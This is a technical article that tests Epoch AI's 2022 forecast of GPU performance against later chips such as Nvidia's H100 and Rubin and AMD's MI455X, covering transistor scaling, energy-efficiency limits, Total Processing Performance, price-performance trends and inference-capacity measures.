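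None of these figures is close to the model's median floor of 1.35 million transistors per core. If Nvidia could build cores with that few transistors, Rubin's 336 billion would be enough for about 249,000 cores, and Epoch's equation would put such a chip at 680 trillion FLOP/s. The gap shows that makers have been using additional transistors for purposes other than adding cores. It isn't evidence about whether the floor is right, since no large GPU maker has tried to reach it.

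Tensor cores are one of those purposes. A tensor core performs many multiplications and additions in one step, without the overhead of a separate instruction for each. Both the H100 and Rubin have four tensor cores per block, but Nvidia has doubled the work each one does per tick compared with the previous generation. This requires more transistors but doesn't change the number of ordinary cores.

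The ordinary cores still matter to designers because they do the steps between matrix multiplications. But a customer who trains neural networks gains more from faster tensor cores than from a higher FP32 vector rate. Tensor cores can also take over some FP32 work. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin at 400 trillion operations per second for FP32 matrix multiplication, three times its vector rate, whereas AMD's MI455X reaches 315 trillion on both. The MI455X is therefore 2.4 times as fast as Rubin by vector rate, the measure Epoch forecast, but slower at FP32 matrix multiplication.

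### Several dies in one package

Rubin's rate is nearly double the H100's because Rubin has two dies and the H100 has one. Each Rubin die contributes 65 trillion FLOP/s, slightly less than the H100's 67 trillion. The B200's rate per die is lower, at about 37 trillion.

The dies are also about the same size. The H100's measures 814 mm², and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each of Rubin's at around 800 mm², the limit of what the manufacturing equipment can print. So in more than three years, and with a process one generation newer, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs gained no FP32 vector performance per unit of area, and all of the increase came from adding a second die.

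The H100 and Rubin both deliver about 80 billion FLOP/s per square millimetre, even though transistors per die rose from 80 billion to 168 billion between them. This was a design choice and not a physical limit, since the RTX 5090 delivers about 140 billion FLOP/s per square millimetre on a 750 mm² die made with an older process than Rubin's.

Performance per die is less informative for AMD's GPUs, because their compute dies are much smaller. Eight of the MI300X's 12 dies are for compute, and the other four handle connections and cache, according to HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal*. Each compute die delivers 20 trillion floating-point operations per second, compared with 39 trillion in the MI455X.

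According to Tom's Hardware, AMD stacks four of the newer chip's compute dies on each of two larger dies that contain cache and wiring. Another layer of packaging connects the two larger dies to each other, to two input-output dies and to the memory. AMD makes only the compute dies on TSMC's 2 nm process and uses 3 nm for the others, since cache and connections gain little from denser transistors. Moving cache and connections off the compute dies leaves more of the expensive 2 nm silicon for arithmetic.

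Epoch AI excluded three-dimensional designs from the forecast, but AMD's fastest GPU, the MI455X, is a modest version of one. It stacks finished dies that each have a single layer of transistors, which is still far from the many-layered chips optimists have in mind. The forecast's model takes one process size and assumes a single chip of constant size, which no longer describes how AMD builds this GPU.

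Larger packages use more power. The A100 draws up to 400 watts, the H100 700 and the MI355X 1,400. AMD has not disclosed a figure for the MI455X, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) infers more than 2,000 from the consumption of a full rack. At 2,000 watts, the MI455X would have 16 times the A100's peak rate for five times its power, or about a third of the energy per operation. Such efficiency gains have so far kept heat from stopping performance growth, but only with liquid cooling.

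There may also be limits to adding dies. Nvidia had planned a four-die package, but HWCooling cites unconfirmed reports that the company cancelled it because of technical problems.

### How far shrinking has come

The nanometer figures in process names have continued to fall at about the rate Epoch expected. Its trend line for all GPUs gives about 4 nm for mid-2026. The line for the most advanced GPUs reaches 1.5 nm around 2030. If that line falls at the same rate as the general trend, it gives 2.5 nm for mid-2026, which is between Rubin's 3 nm and the 2 nm of the MI455X's compute dies.

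The MI455X's 2 nm process already rules out about a fifth of the values in Epoch's distribution for the process size at which shrinking ends, because those values are above 2 nm. ServeTheHome notes that TSMC's 2 nm process is the company's first with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current's path on every side. These are still field-effect transistors, so the forecast still applies to the chip in that important respect.

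Transistor density has risen more slowly than the chips' process names suggest. The A100 has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre, the H100 98 million and Rubin roughly 210 million. Density rose 3.2-fold from the A100 to Rubin, but it would have risen 5.4-fold if their process names, "7 nm" and "3 nm", were literal measurements.

The gap is likely to widen. In April 2025 TSMC announced its A14 process, named for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm, with production planned for 2028. The company expects a little over 20% more logic density than at 2 nm, although the names imply a doubling. A14's nominal 1.4 nm would also be below Epoch's median limit of 1.5 nm, two years before the forecast's median date for the end of shrinking, and 58% of the simulated limits would then be wrong. This would be little evidence about physical limits, since process names are not lengths.

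The industry's plans for the 2030s rely less on shrinking each transistor. The Belgian research centre imec has published a roadmap in which process names fall to 0.2 nm by 2036, well below Epoch's "hard boundary" of 0.7 nm and less than the width of a silicon atom. From about 2032, the roadmap relies on stacking the two types of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other, which saves area even if neither shrinks. Such dates can slip, and the international roadmap has already delayed its finest printed lines by five years. But imec expects the next large gains in density to come in the years when Epoch's model predicts growth will end, and from the kind of stacked design that the model leaves out.

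## How Epoch's own measurements changed after 2022

Cores and transistor sizes matter to AI developers only insofar as they make neural networks cheaper to run. In 2023 Epoch began to measure that cost more directly. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, published that November, studied 47 accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs) that developers had used in notable machine-learning experiments since 2010. It compared them with the 1,948 GPUs behind the forecast.

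| Quantity (machine-learning chips) | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| FP32 rate | 2.3 |
| Number of transistors | 2.9 |
| FP32 rate per watt | 3.0 |
| Number of cores | 3.4 |
| Memory capacity | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 |

The FP32 rate grew as fast on these chips as on GPUs in general, but from a higher level. Epoch found that core counts doubled only every 3.4 years. At that pace, clock rates would have to rise by about 10% a year for the theoretical peak to double every 2.3 years, but Epoch found no significant change in clock rates. Missing data may explain this mismatch, because core counts and clock rates were available for only 42 of the 47 chips.

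Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. Over ten years at these rates, FP32 performance grows 20-fold and memory bandwidth less than sixfold, so a chip has to do more arithmetic with each number it fetches to keep its cores busy. Engineers call this problem the memory wall.

### What shorter numbers added

Epoch also compared each chip's speed in short number formats with its FP32 speed. The average gain was about 5-fold for TF32 (a 19-bit Nvidia format), 8-fold for 16-bit numbers, 13-fold for 8-bit integers and 18-fold for 4-bit integers. These averages exclude chips that ran a short format no faster than a longer one. An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take about seven years at the rate FP32 speed has grown.

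Most of the gain comes with the move from ordinary cores to tensor cores, which the forecast left out, rather than from the shorter numbers themselves. On the H100, that move brings a factor of about 7 with TF32. The factor rises to about 15 with 16-bit numbers and 30 with 8-bit numbers. The step from TF32 to 16 bits doubles the speed although it shortens the number by only three bits, and the step from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed again while halving the number's length.

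The choice of number format can also change how GPUs rank. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most FP32 operations per dollar in the 2023 data, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many when it worked with 4-bit integers. Epoch relied on FP32 alone in 2022, but by late 2023 it was warning that FP32 price-performance is biased against chips designed for machine learning.

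### A limit on energy

A year later, Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecast's two authors, took up the question of power, which the forecast had left out. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum number of operations a chip could perform per joule. CMOS is the standard way of building digital circuits from field-effect transistors, so the paper covers the same kind of chip as the forecast. It considers the energy lost in switching transistors, in charging wires, and through leakage.

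Switching a transistor turns stored energy into heat. Landauer's limit is about 3e-21 joules per bit at room temperature, but a transistor working near that limit would make constant errors, so the paper assumes between 3e-20 and 1e-18 joules per switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs roughly 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at a time, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000.

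Each switch also charges at least one wire. This takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the voltage squared, and capacitance grows with length. The paper uses a range of 12.5 to 190 nm for the average wire length and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the voltage, compared with about 0.7 volts today.

Leakage is the current that trickles through transistors that are switched off. With the older flat transistors, a chip with the H100's 80 billion would have leaked about 520 watts, by the paper's estimate. FinFETs cut this to about a hundredth of a watt, and Ho and colleagues dropped leakage from the final model, which is:

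energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

At the geometric midpoints of the ranges, switching and wires each use about 5e-17 joules per operation. Random sampling from across the ranges gave a geometric mean of 4.7e15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

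The H100 performs about 1.4e12 operations per joule, but on 16-bit numbers. To compare this with the 4-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy an operation uses rises with the square of the number's length, as it does in a simple multiplier circuit. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit becomes 2.9e14 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. In their summary of the paper, they put the remaining room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold, a range of roughly one standard deviation on each side.

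That conversion is open to doubt, because the H100 only doubles in speed when its numbers shrink from 16 bits to 8. If energy use rose in proportion to the number of bits rather than to its square, the limit at 16 bits would be four times higher, and the room for improvement would be more than 800-fold.

### How the energy limit fits the size limit

A limit on transistor size restricts how many transistors fit on a chip of a given area, and therefore how many operations the chip can perform per second. A limit on energy restricts operations per joule, which gives a limit on speed only if the chip's maximum power draw is also specified.

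By the squared rule, a 32-bit operation uses 64 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the energy limit for FP32 is about 7e13 operations per joule. By this estimate, a chip running at that limit on 700 watts, the H100's power, would perform about 5e16 operations per second, 50 times the top of the 2022 ceiling.

If efficiency keeps doubling every three years, a 200-fold improvement on the H100 would take 23 years, until about 2046, and even a 50-fold improvement would take until about 2040. Under the forecast, speed stops growing around 2033. So the papers don't contradict each other, because in both, designers become unable to shrink transistors further well before they run out of ways to save energy.

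But the energy limit depends on transistor size. Ho and colleagues calculated wire length as five times the gate pitch, because that is roughly the ratio in the H100. Their most pessimistic pitch, 38 nm, is the industry roadmap's target for 2037. Their most optimistic, 2.5 nm, comes from the spacing of the silicon crystal, which is also one of the five published estimates behind the forecast. If the gate pitch stopped shrinking at 38 nm, with everything else at the middle of its range, each operation would need about 2.5 times as much energy, and the room for improvement would fall from about 200-fold to about 80-fold.

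The paper gives another reason to distrust the forecast's 1e22 to 1e23 operations per dollar. At the authors' price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. At the estimated efficiency limit, that is enough for about 2.6e21 FP32 operations, so the cost of electricity alone would keep even a free GPU from reaching the forecast's figure. Electricity is a much smaller part of the cost today. The authors estimate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years.

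All this is a best case, because the model includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. According to the paper, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules and a whole 16-bit operation takes about 0.15. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes some 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

### Total Processing Performance

Once chips supported half a dozen number formats, Epoch needed a way to compare one chip's 16-bit rate with another's 8-bit rate. For its work on prices, it uses Total Processing Performance, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand.

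The H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and multiplying the two numbers gives 1.58e16. At 8 bits it performs 1,980 trillion, which gives the same product. A chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision therefore gains nothing on this measure, although a developer whose model works equally well with shorter numbers gets twice the speed.

The 990 trillion is a dense rate, meaning the chip performs every multiplication. Makers often advertise a rate twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip. The usual figure for Rubin is 17.5 quadrillion operations per second at 8 bits. If that is also a dense rate, Rubin's Total Processing Performance is 1.4e17, or 8.8 times the H100's. If it includes skipped multiplications, the ratio is 4.4.

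| | H100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 vector rate (trillion FLOP/s) | 67 | 130 | 1.9 |
| Total Processing Performance (trillion bit-operations per second) | 15,840 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

Under the dense reading, the ratio of 8.8 is the product of three nearly equal factors. Rubin has two dies instead of one, each die has 2.1 times as many transistors, and each transistor contributes 2.1 times as much Total Processing Performance. In FP32, only the extra die increased performance.

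Between the H100's release and Rubin's, this measure doubled every 1.1 years. That almost exactly matches the version of Huang's law that Epoch rejected in 2022 as a large overstatement. Both results can be correct, because Epoch tested the law on FP32 while Nvidia was putting its new transistors into tensor cores. Two chips are a weak basis for a trend, but they do show that the quantity Epoch forecast captures little of a modern AI chip's performance. The ordinary cores' FP32 rate, multiplied by 32 bits, equals 14% of the H100's Total Processing Performance and 3% of Rubin's.

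### Price-performance since 2023

Epoch AI combined this measure with its estimates of chip sales to calculate how much computing the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It added up the Total Processing Performance of the chips sold in a quarter and divided the total by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The calculation covers 24 types of chip, including some from Google, Amazon and Huawei.

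Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Blackwell's share of tracked spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later.

The 49% therefore mostly reflects one change of generation, spread over three years. The rate would have been much higher if the period had begun in mid-2024, and much lower if it had ended then. The true uncertainty is also probably wider than the interval, because a handful of Nvidia products dominate the twelve quarters, which are therefore not independent observations. A longer comparison gives the figure some support, though. Epoch finds that the GB300, a late Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much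 as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs 200 times as much computation. That is 37 times as much computation per dollar over about nine years, which also comes to 49% a year.

FP32 performance per dollar appears to have fallen from the H100 to the GB300, even though Total Processing Performance per dollar rose 2.3-fold. The P100's launch price of $5,700 is about $7,700 in today's money, which puts the GB300 near $42,000. An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. If the GB300's FP32 vector rate is close to the 75 trillion operations per second of the B200, a related Blackwell chip, the GB300 delivers about 30% less FP32 performance per dollar than the H100.

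Prices add more uncertainty to the series than the performance figures do. Nvidia doesn't publish prices for most of these chips, so Epoch used reported transactions and executives' statements. It priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, with no profit margin for Google or Amazon, which makes performance per dollar look higher than it would be for an outside buyer. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e has nearly six times the H100's performance per dollar. These chips barely affect the average because so much of the spending went to Nvidia.

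### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch's studies now give several growth rates for what seems to be the same thing. Converted to annual rates, they are:

| Published | Quantity per dollar | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | FP32 rate, top GPU of each month | 2006–2021 | 26% |
| June 2022 | FP32 rate, 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 33% |
| November 2023 | FP32 rate, machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 39% |
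| November 2026 | Computing, successive chip generations | Since the early 2010s | 32% |
| 2026 | Total Processing Performance, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 49% |

The 33% rate comes from the June 2022 study, which found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Over a decade, that rate would make computing 17 times cheaper, compared with 54 times cheaper at 49% a year.

Part of the difference may be noise. The 2023 estimate for machine-learning chips has an interval of 27% to 54% a year, which includes every other rate in the table except the 26%. The intervals for the 33% and 49% estimates share only one value, 36%, where the first ends and the second begins.

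Those two studies also measure different things. The 2022 study gave every GPU model equal weight regardless of sales, and counted a new model from the day of its release. The spending-weighted series counts a chip when customers pay for it, so a better chip has almost no effect until they can buy it in volume. Unlike the 2022 study, it also counts tensor cores. The 2022 study mostly covered gaming cards, while Epoch's current database, according to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, includes chips that developers have used to train notable models and others clearly made for machine learning.

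Performance per chip has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the growth in machine-learning performance at about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or 110-fold in a decade. At the pace Epoch measured in 2023, FP32 performance would have grown 20-fold in a decade. The five- to six-fold difference is in line with the gains Epoch had measured from tensor cores and lower-precision number formats.

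Less of that extra growth is now available. According to the same overview, chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, with common formats down from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Halving 4 bits twice more would leave a single bit. Using shorter numbers doesn't in itself raise Total Processing Performance, so running out of these gains should slow its growth less than that of raw operations per second.

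The overview gives two inconsistent rates for how quickly leading chips become more energy efficient. One is 40% a year, and the other is a doubling every 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. Its example fits the slower rate, since the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which came out four and a half years earlier.

### Memory and communication

Every figure so far is a theoretical peak, and a chip that serves a trained model to users may fall far short of it. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model produces, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a record of the conversation so far from memory. With few users, it spends most of its time waiting for that data. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, frequently limits inference (running a trained model). Large models also have to be spread over many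 chips, which must exchange results at every step.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test in which a Rubin system's output varied 60-fold while its peak performance stayed the same. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced nearly 49,000 tokens per second, but only 32 per user. The system can serve many requests each time it reads the model's parameters, so handling more requests at once makes better use of its arithmetic capacity but makes each user wait longer.

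In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explained the change by saying that improvements in inference "can be much larger than raw compute speed (FLOP/s) suggests".

According to Nexithon Technologies, Epoch estimates that a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out in many steps), but only 2.5 times its 8-bit FLOP/s. Communication between GPUs accounts for some of this tenfold gap. Nvidia sells nearly the same silicon in groups of 72 closely connected GPUs and in groups of eight, and the larger groups have about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU. Dividing the gap by 1.9 leaves a factor of about five, which is presumably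 due mainly to memory.

These capacities are modelled for one kind of work, so the factor of 25 shouldn't be read as a general speed-up. The newer chip's advantage would probably be much smaller for a small model that fits easily in an H100's memory. For agentic work, though, the effect is large enough to show in the total for all chips. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to Epoch's sales data and found that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.
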